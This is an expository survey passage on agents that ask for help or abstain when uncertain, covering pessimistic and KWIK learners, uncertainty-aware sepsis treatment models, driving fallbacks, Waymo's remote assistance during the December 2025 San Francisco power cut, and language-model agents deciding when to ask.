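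The main safety result in "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, even if the designer never thought of it.

The proof uses a world model that matches reality until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so no evidence can favor the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks for help.

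The guarantee depends on how much probability the agent initially gives this imagined model. If it gives 2% and β is 99.9%, the chance that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least 1 − 0.001/0.02, or 95%. If it gives one in a million, β must be much closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the supervisor could control the agent for an initial period, which would raise the probability of the true model and of the imagined one along with it.

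The result doesn't distinguish harmful new events from useful ones, so the agent may also avoid a harmless improvement that nobody has tried. It also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to match the supervisor or how many requests it makes before then. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable in general and hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties. Plaut and colleagues cite the intractability as their reason for using distances instead.

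### Learners that admit ignorance

An earlier paper, *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), defines a learner that must either give an accurate prediction or answer "I don't know". When it answers "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, perhaps with some noise. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen level, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

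In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron always starts a fight unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs. A learning algorithm can keep a list of these pairs and make a prediction only when every remaining pair implies the same result. Otherwise it says it doesn't know, observes what happens and removes at least one pair from the list. It therefore gives that answer at most 89 times. An algorithm that memorised the result for every group of patrons might have to give it 1,024 times.

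When all the remaining pairs in this ensemble agree, they must be right, because the true pair is still on the list. The ensemble in the robot filter had no such guarantee, so all its members could agree on a wrong prediction when the car reached a slippery patch.

A learner that is forbidden to make mistakes can have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a result is positive only if certain yes-or-no conditions all hold, and the learner has to find out which of 40 conditions matter. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can do this with at most 41 of them. Li and colleagues show that a learner that isn't allowed any could have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

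Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make some mistakes in return for saying "I don't know" less often. Plaut and colleagues also allow mistakes, but their distance test limits how dangerous each one can be.

Li and colleagues developed their framework mainly for exploration. In the reinforcement learning methods they discuss, the agent should visit unknown states to learn more.

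### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (AISTATS 2026), Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the supervisor and give the agent a safe way to abstain. At each step, the agent either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it already has. That policy can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit.

The agent's policy works well at one known point, and a state's distance from that point measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. New states come independently from a fixed distribution, and the agent sees the result of its policy only when it uses that policy.

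Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary by considering a case where the average distance of states from the familiar point is infinite, because a few states are extremely far away. If the loss grows with distance, any agent that acts in its first step regardless of the state has infinite expected regret. This includes standard algorithms that begin by trying every action.

They also prove that in some cases no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero. Suppose every state in a run of T steps is at distance T. The policy may earn 1 everywhere, or it may get steadily worse with distance. One trial would show which is true but could lose about L × T, while abstaining throughout could give up a reward of T. This dilemma is much like the one in Heaven or Hell.

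Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius of ln T, and divides the region into small cells.
2. Outside the region, the agent always abstains.
3. Inside, it follows its policy and records the average reward in each cell.
4. If the average in a cell is negative even after allowing for error, the agent abstains there from then on.

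For T = 500,000, the radius is about 13. If the reward is 1 minus the distance, a mistake inside the region loses at most about 12. The agent can withstand a limited number of such losses while it learns where its policy works.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 steps. They drew the states from either a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. The reward was either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations, while a standard algorithm did well in three but very badly when extreme states were common and dangerous.

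With the Cauchy distribution, about 5% of states lie outside the region at 500,000 steps. If the policy would have worked in those states too, the agent gives up about 5% of the reward it could have earned. It never learns that the policy would have worked, because abstaining gives it no information about those states.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a mistake in their model is irreparable only for a run of a given length, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. They suggest that future work include states the agent can never escape. Their method also assumes a fixed distribution and has no guarantee if conditions change during the run, which is a serious limit for a safeguard against distribution shift.

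### Can the agent measure similarity?

The proofs by Plaut and colleagues require a measure of distance that reflects danger, which an ordinary measure may not do. In the last column of the cliff-walking grid, for example, a supervisor moves down to reach the goal, but the same move one square to the left goes off the cliff. The distance threshold for asking for help must therefore be less than one square. The guarantee then holds, but only because the agent asks at least once in every square it enters.

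Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable description of the state could place such situations far apart. If the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, for example, the description should treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. They add that the agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, only the distance to the nearest stored answer. They argue that detecting unfamiliar states should be easier than constructing a full description.

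This reply helps only partly, because if the distance ignores the relevant difference, the agent will wrongly conclude that it is safe. In CoinRun, practical detectors missed the one change that mattered, a misplaced coin. Plaut and colleagues concede that their assumption amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which remains a major open problem. They also cannot drop the assumption, since they prove that without local generalisation no algorithm can avoid catastrophe in general, even when the supervisor's policy is easy to learn.

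### Is the supervisor always there, and safe enough?

The supervisor in these proofs answers every request immediately and follows a fixed policy. The agent starts with no knowledge, so it relies on the supervisor most at the beginning. Even when the rate at which it asks for help approaches zero, the total number of requests can keep growing, and an organisation with thousands of agents would have to answer every request from each of them.

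Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes systems should have a designated supervisor, such as a doctor who oversees an AI doctor or a driver who can take over a vehicle. Liaw and Plaut concede that supervision may become impractical as the number of systems grows, which is one reason they study abstention. But abstention requires a safe default action, which some systems lack.

The guarantee is also relative to the supervisor. If the supervisor has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step, an agent with no regret has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should use a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, perhaps people should avoid the application.

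### What happens with more dimensions?

The bounds get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. In the main theorem on reward, the bounds on both the ask rate and the average regret contain the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows this factor without the constants and other terms multiplying it.

| Dimensions | Factor after 1 million steps | Steps until the factor reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
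| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

At ten steps per second, a trillion steps would take more than 3,000 years. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem allows a robot that compares raw images to ask for help on almost every step. These are worst-case limits. An agent may need far less help if its states vary in only a few important ways, but the theorem does not show how to find those ways.

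Plaut and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of answers needed to cover the space and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with existing data so that the agent does not have to cover the whole space by asking. Liaw and Plaut, whose bound has a similar weakness, suggest using each result to learn about neighbouring cells and expanding the trusted region around cells that prove safe.

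The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. In the earlier paper, the default learner keeps a weight for each of up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε sets how closely these policies must approximate the full class. With d = 5 and ε = 0.001, that is about 10²³ policies. Plaut and colleagues expect that existing online learning methods, which search for a good policy without listing every policy, could make the algorithm more efficient.

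## Sepsis treatment: advice that comes with a measure of ignorance

The algorithms in the previous section learn by querying a supervisor. An agent trained on old hospital records cannot query anyone about those patients or find out what another dose would have done. The records contain little data on the kinds of patient doctors rarely saw and the doses they rarely gave, so the agent's advice in those cases is uncertain. Researchers have tried attaching a measure of this uncertainty to the advice, so that clinicians can tell when to discount what the agent recommends.

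Their main test case is sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses for each patient are still uncertain.

### Learning doses from old records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an agent called the AI Clinician on 13,666 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They did this in five steps:

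1. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis.
2. They grouped similar moments in these records into 750 patient states, using 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. Death and discharge bring the total to 752.
3. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, including none, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another and converted the counts into probabilities.
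5. They computed the policy with the highest expected return, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.

Komorowski and colleagues then estimated the policy's value from the records of 128 other hospitals. The median estimate was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time.

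No patient received treatment on the agent's advice, so these figures come from reweighting the records. Each step's weight is the probability that the agent would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that doctors would. For this calculation, the agent takes its recommended action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. A step where doctors took the recommended action gets a weight of about 20 if they choose that action 5% of the time. A step where they took a different action gets about 0.001 if they choose that one 40% of the time. The weights multiply over a patient's stay, so the estimate depends mostly on the few patients whose doctors agreed with the agent.

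Critics found that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors' policy under this method. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that such a score reflects only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician's score does not have this bias, since the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also say that it is nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

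### Rare patients and rare doses

The training records contain roughly 200,000 decisions, an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 combinations of patient state and action. But doctors tend to use only a few doses in each state, so many combinations have far fewer examples. As a precaution, Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times.

In their reply, they report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An average state has about 260 recorded decisions, so 5% is only 13 decisions. If each of those involved a different patient, two more deaths would raise the estimated death rate from 15% to 31%.

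Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because small samples can produce extreme estimates by luck. If a treatment has an 80% survival rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first five patients to receive it will all survive, making it look perfect. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least.

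### Two kinds of uncertainty beside each dose

Festor and colleagues applied the method from the cliff-walking tests described earlier to the intensive-care records. Their agent estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for each of the 25 actions in each of the 752 states. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in the most common states and high only in rarely visited ones.

They also sketched a screen that would show the clinician a recommended dose, a confidence score based on epistemic uncertainty, and a measure of how much the patient's outcome could vary, based on aleatoric uncertainty. The two measures call for different responses:

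- If epistemic uncertainty is high, the agent has too little data to give useful advice, so the clinician should discount it or ask another expert.
- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the advice has good support in the data but the outcome is still unpredictable, so the clinician should watch the patient closely.

The study was a proof of concept using past records. Festor and colleagues did not set a threshold or show the screen to clinicians, and they acknowledge that real patients do not fall neatly into 752 states.

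The fixed states could also hide an unfamiliar patient. The AI Clinician assigns each new patient to the most similar state, however poor the match, so a patient with a disease absent from the records could land in a common state and receive a low epistemic score. Checking the patient's distance from the centre of that state could catch some of these cases.

Festor and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the patients with the highest uncertainty and leave the others under the AI's care. This would require much more evidence than using uncertainty to discount advice, because patients with low uncertainty would get less human attention.

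### When more records do not help

A low score can be misleading even for a common kind of patient. Suppose doctors give a high dose mainly to patients who look worse in some way that nobody records. In the records, 400 of 1,000 patients on the high dose die, compared with 200 of 1,000 on the low dose. An agent trained on these records would predict with high confidence that the high dose is harmful, even if that dose saved lives. More records of the same kind would only increase that confidence, and the models in an ensemble trained on them would make similar predictions.

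Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, describe a real example of missing information. Their agent consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Some families had decided with the doctors to stop aggressive treatment, but the training data did not include those decisions. (Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients from their data.)

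The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that records show what clinicians chose but not what would have happened under another treatment. It recommends treating most of these algorithms' outputs as hypotheses to test.

The doctors' choices are also an uncertain standard of safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous situations, such as giving a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. Doctors had done this in 54% of the cases where blood pressure was that low. Some may have had good reasons, since these patients were often less ill in other ways.

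The original AI Clinician made 6% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, and retraining it with a penalty for the four hazards widened that gap to 12%. Rules against specific hazards can catch a dangerous dose in a familiar state, which a flag for missing data would not. However, experts disagree on the exact threshold for dangerously low blood pressure.

### Handing over before the patient gets worse

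In tests by Nanayakkara and colleagues, the members of an ensemble disagreed more as a patient's condition worsened, partly because severe states were uncommon in the training data. A flag based on this disagreement would tend to go off late. While a patient is stable, the agent can usually correct a poor dose an hour later, but in a critical state a wrong dose can do irreversible harm, and a clinician who takes over then may have few good options left.

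An alternative is to ask whether the clinician should take over now or one step later. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of surviving if the clinician takes over now, but 82% if the agent chooses one more dose first. If the burden of a handover is equivalent to losing 2 percentage points of survival, the agent should hand over now, even if the patient's state is familiar.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, developed a method that makes this comparison. Deferring here means letting an expert choose the action for one step. The method draws many possible models of how patients respond, all consistent with the data. In each one, it compares the value of acting now with the value of deferring now, allowing for later deferrals in both cases. The agent defers if

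P(value of acting < value of deferring − c) > τ

where c is the price of the expert's time and τ is a threshold. If deferring is better by more than c in 70 of 100 models, the probability is 0.7, and the agent defers at τ = 0.5. Joshi and colleagues recommend a lower c in critical care than in chronic care, so that the agent defers more readily.

They tested the method on an artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and records of HIV treatment, but not on sepsis. In the artificial problem, the agent's bad choices come several steps before the harm. A version that considered only the immediate reward deferred after the patient had reached the bad state, while the full method deferred earlier, when the rewards still looked good.

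The table shows each method's average return and, in brackets, the share of steps on which it deferred. The "immediate" method accounts for only the next reward.

| Task | Agent alone | Expert alone | Immediate | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
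| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of treatment appear quickly, but it mattered much more in the artificial problem and the HIV cases. The full method did better than the expert alone on most tasks because it left decisions to the agent where the agent was better.

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty helped on the HIV records. When Joshi and colleagues used a single model instead of many, the return fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first case and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the second. The return hardly changed on the other two tasks. In two sample deferrals from those tasks, epistemic uncertainty made up only about 1% of the total uncertainty, so a flag based on it might not have fired even though handing over was worthwhile.

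The experts in these tests were computer policies, not people, and they took over immediately. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert may be biased, in which case deferring would pass that bias on to patients. For sepsis, the method would also need a reliable estimate of what happens after each dose, which the records may not provide.

Deferral is easier to learn when the results of alternative treatments are known. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) describes a prescribing agent that can defer to the doctor. When it defers, it receives the reward for the doctor's recorded choice, plus a fixed adjustment. The agent learned to act in the cases where doctors performed worst and to defer in the rest. In sepsis, nobody can look up whether another dose would have been better, so it is harder to learn where doctors need help.

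### How doctors respond to doubtful advice

A warning beside the dose helps only if clinicians notice poor advice and respond well. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*) tested whether 38 intensive-care physicians would do so in a simulated ward. The patient was a mannequin and the nurse was a researcher. Each physician saw six patients and received treatment advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients.

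The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. In the 2022 safety assessment, about 2% of the original AI Clinician's choices were hazardous. If the physicians' rates held for such a system, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and about 280 of the 980 safe ones. A reliable measure of uncertainty could reduce both kinds of error.

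Such a measure could also go unread. Eye-tracking data from half the physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the AI's explanations when the recommendations were unsafe.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied advice from a working system. The system finds the 100 most similar recorded cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, without using reinforcement learning. With 12 possible treatments, each has only about eight cases on average.

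On the records of 6,928 patients, the system's treatment choices had a higher estimated value overall than the doctors'. The system was significantly less useful when the plausible treatments differed widely or many clinical measurements were abnormal. But it did no worse on the most severely ill patients than on the others, so severity alone would be a poor trigger for a warning.

Sivaraman and colleagues then asked 228 US physicians to choose treatments for up to six complex cases, which five sepsis experts had assessed in advance. Without AI advice, the physicians chose one of the best treatments 47% of the time. With a single AI recommendation, they did so 56% of the time, although they would have done so only 32% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Many physicians seem to have used a poor recommendation as a starting point and chosen a similar but better treatment.

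The improvement over no advice was not statistically significant, but the result is still a reason for caution about hiding advice whenever the system is uncertain. Physicians who saw two or three options made about as many good choices as those without advice, and some complained that the options conflicted but seemed equally certain.

When shown a single recommendation, physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI suggested, and this shift was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. A warning might have helped them in those cases, but neither this experiment nor the ward simulation included a measure of the AI's uncertainty. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that future systems flag complex cases and present advice differently for them.

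## Driving: a cautious fallback in simulation and a robotaxi fleet's requests for help

A clinician usually has time to question doubtful advice, but a car at an intersection may have only seconds. A driving agent therefore needs a cautious manoeuvre it can carry out by itself, such as braking. Researchers have tested such fallbacks in simulation. Robotaxis can also ask remote staff for help, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many to do so at once.

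### Braking for what the training left out

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an agent to drive a 16-metre truck on a simulated one-way motorway. Every second, the agent decides whether to change lanes and whether to speed up or slow down slightly. It can also brake hard. In training, the surrounding cars had target speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second.

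The agent uses an ensemble of ten networks. Each one computes a Q-value as the sum of two parts:

Q = f + βp

The first part, f, learns from experience. The second part, p, keeps its random starting values, and β scales it. Where there is plenty of data, f learns to compensate for p, so the ten networks' estimates agree. In unfamiliar situations f has not learned to do this, so the estimates differ.

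The signal is the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean. In familiar traffic, the signal for the chosen action settled at about 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. The agent rules out every action whose signal is above the threshold and takes the best remaining action. If none is left, it stays in its lane and brakes hard.

In one test, a vehicle had stopped in the truck's lane and slower traffic blocked the next lane. At 25 metres per second, the truck needs about 78 metres to stop if it brakes hard and 312 metres if it brakes gently, but its sensors reach only 200 metres. An ordinary deep Q-network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble agent also favoured keeping its speed at first, but its signal crossed the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came into range, and it braked hard in time.

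In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The ordinary agent pulled out in front of it and caused a collision. The ensemble agent's signal was above 0.025 for changing lanes but only about 0.015 for staying in its lane and slowing gently, so it waited for the car to pass before changing lanes. Because the threshold applies to each action separately, the agent could reject one manoeuvre without making an emergency stop.

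These are individual examples, so they show that the fallback can prevent a crash but not how often it does.

### Crossing traffic that drives too fast

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured collision rates with the same kind of ensemble. In training, the other cars had target speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. The fallback was to give way, braking harder than usual. The threshold was 0.2, ten times the motorway threshold, because the signal varied more in familiar traffic.

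The fallback prevented every collision in the familiar test episodes and most collisions when the other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second. It helped even in familiar traffic because some dangerous situations had been rare in training, so the networks' outputs for them still differed.

The next version of the agent could distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, had each of ten networks estimate the whole distribution of returns, much as Clements and colleagues did in the windy ledge task. The agent drives a truck across a road where buildings or other obstacles may hide approaching cars. The other cars never brake for the truck, which makes collisions more frequent and the agents easier to compare.

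If either kind of uncertainty is too high, the truck stops before the intersection. If it can no longer stop in time, it takes the action the agent recommends. Hoel and colleagues chose this rule because a truck that braked whenever uncertainty was too high could stop in the intersection and cause more collisions.

The table shows results in familiar traffic. A lower limit makes the agent use the fallback more readily.

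| Limit on aleatoric uncertainty | Limit on epistemic uncertainty | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 49 s |

With the aleatoric limit at 1.5, adding the epistemic limit eliminated the remaining collisions and lengthened the crossing by about 2 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric limit instead eliminated them too, but lengthened the crossing by 24 seconds. Flagging missing knowledge was therefore useful even when the traffic followed the same rules as in training.

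Hoel and colleagues also raised the other cars' top speed from 15 to 25 metres per second. An ensemble agent without an epistemic limit then had many more collisions. A strict limit cut collisions almost to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed.

The size of the random part, β, had little effect on driving in familiar traffic. But when β was too small, the networks' outputs differed too little on the fast cars to trigger the flag. A designer who tested the agent only in familiar traffic could overlook this fault.

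### Asking an expert for several steps at a time

A driving agent can also request help while it is learning. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross intersections without traffic lights. The agent controls only the car's speed, based on camera images, laser scans and the car's own motion. Help comes from an expert, a rule-based driving program that has access to the state of every nearby vehicle and is available only during training.

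The agent has several estimates of the distribution of returns for each action. It computes two signals from them:

- For epistemic uncertainty, it averages the worst outcomes in each estimate and calculates how much these averages differ. It then takes the mean over all actions.
- For aleatoric uncertainty, it calculates the spread of the worst outcomes for the action it is about to take.

The agent asks for advice if either signal exceeds a chosen percentile of that signal's recent values, so the thresholds change as the agent learns. At the 90th percentile, for example, a signal with a stable distribution would trigger a request on about one step in ten, even if the agent had mastered every state it met. This rule helps spread advice across training, but it would be a poor test of whether a state is unfamiliar in absolute terms.

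Once the agent asks, it follows the expert for a set number of steps, then has to drive alone for a pause before it can ask again. A budget also limits advice to a fraction of the training steps. The table shows how often the car completed its route in tests on new intersections, at 75% and 100% of the maximum traffic density. In each row with advice, the pause was as long as the period of advice.

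| Advice in training | Budget | Success at 75% density | Success at full density |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 55% |
| 1 step at a time | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 5 steps at a time | 25% | 69% | 58% |
| 5 steps at a time | 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 5 steps at a time | 75% | 64% | 47% |

Single steps of advice did not help. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that one step of a manoeuvre such as a lane change teaches the agent little, whereas five steps let it experience more of the manoeuvre. With too large an advice budget, the agent did worse than with no advice, apparently because it relied too much on the expert.

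Letting the agent stop using the expert early, once its own action looked better, reversed much of this harm. At the 75% budget, it raised success in the lighter traffic from 64% to 72%, but at the 50% budget it made results slightly worse. Results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a fallback for use after training. The car brakes to a stop if aleatoric uncertainty is higher than it was on 90% of the steps in a validation set. This raised the best agent's success rate from 74% to 76% in lighter traffic and from 61% to 67% at full density. The fallback responds to risk from chance rather than to unfamiliar states.

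In these simulations, the expert answers immediately and has only one car to help. A stopped car may run out of time, but it cannot delay an ambulance.

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates a large fleet of driverless cars. The cars use learned systems and are not simply reinforcement learning agents, but they are relevant here because they also request help from a supervisor when they are uncertain.

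Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car starts each request for help and can use or reject the answer. Remote staff do not watch each car continuously. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A signal typically took 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 0.25 seconds between a car and a centre abroad.

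According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that its remote assistance staff had never driven its cars remotely on US roads. It said some of them could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had done this only in training.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often staff help their cars. Although Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, the report describes one that relied on incorrect information from remote staff and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

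### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the state regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for their answer.

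Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so most crossings did not involve a long delay.

The first lights went dark around noon, and the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and worked faster to park the cars or return them to depots.

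Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, counts at least 63 retrievals.

SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times. The figure includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The filing does not report how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited for answers or how many staff were on duty.

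Some of the stopped cars were themselves a hazard. SFCTA reports that at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to emergency line calls.

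### When every car asks at once

A simple calculation shows how a support team that is usually more than large enough can suddenly fall far behind. The numbers are all illustrative and are not Waymo's staffing figures.

Suppose 800 cars share ten remote staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day, each car requests help once every four hours of driving, so the fleet sends about 3.3 requests per minute, and the staff can answer ten. If the cars send requests independently, the staff receive more than ten in a given minute less than 0.1% of the time.

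Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet sends about 40 requests in the first minute, four times what the staff can answer. After 20 minutes, about 370 cars are waiting. The queue stops growing only when 200 cars are still driving, because they send just ten requests per minute. By then, ten cars are getting answers and 590 are waiting, and each request waits 59 minutes before the staff start to answer it.

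| Situation | Driving time between requests | Staff | Cars waiting | Wait before an answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 240 minutes | 10 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Power cut | 20 minutes | 10 | 590 | 59 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 minutes | 20 | 380 | 19 minutes |
| Power cut, 90% fewer requests | 200 minutes | 10 | Almost none | Almost none |

Doubling the staff still leaves nearly half the fleet waiting. The company would need about 38 people to keep up when one event makes all the cars ask for help at once. On a normal day, when cars ask independently, only three or four people are busy.

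When cars share a queue for help, the penalty for asking rises with the number of cars already waiting. Asking may be sensible when an answer takes ten seconds, but not when it takes an hour and the car is blocking an intersection. A car whose requests depend only on its own uncertainty would ask in both cases.

The calculation also assumes that every car can drive away as soon as it gets an answer, but in San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

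More staff would not help if the cars could not reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over when the cars cannot contact staff in time. Pulling over is better than waiting in a traffic lane, but the car has to find a safe place to stop without help.

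### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. A Waymo product director told the city that cars in such a region do not need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

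Like the last row of the table, this reduces the number of requests instead of adding staff. One decision by the company replaces many separate requests about the same problem, but it removes a check on each car's decisions. Police directed traffic at some intersections during the power cut, and a car that treated one of these as an ordinary four-way stop could make a mistake.

The change also addresses only one reason that many cars can get into trouble at once. Information about a power cut can help a car decide what to do at a dark traffic light, but not whether it can drive through a flooded street. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after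 robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

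## Language-model agents that stop to ask

Agents built on language models write and run code, query databases and handle accounts. They are often unsure what the goal is, because the person who set the task left something out, whereas a robotaxi at a dark traffic light knows its destination and is unsure only about its next move. Most language-model agents can ask their user a question at any time, so the hard part is recognising when to ask.

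### A state made of text

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another program, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result as text. The agent's state is the whole history of instructions, actions and results, so the agent almost never meets the same state twice and a visit count is useless. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever such an agent acts, it implicitly chooses not to ask.

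Lin and colleagues recommend that an agent look up a missing fact but ask the user about an ambiguous request, because no search can settle what the user meant. They class this ambiguity as aleatoric, yet one answer from the user removes it, as in Young's example of the hidden bit.

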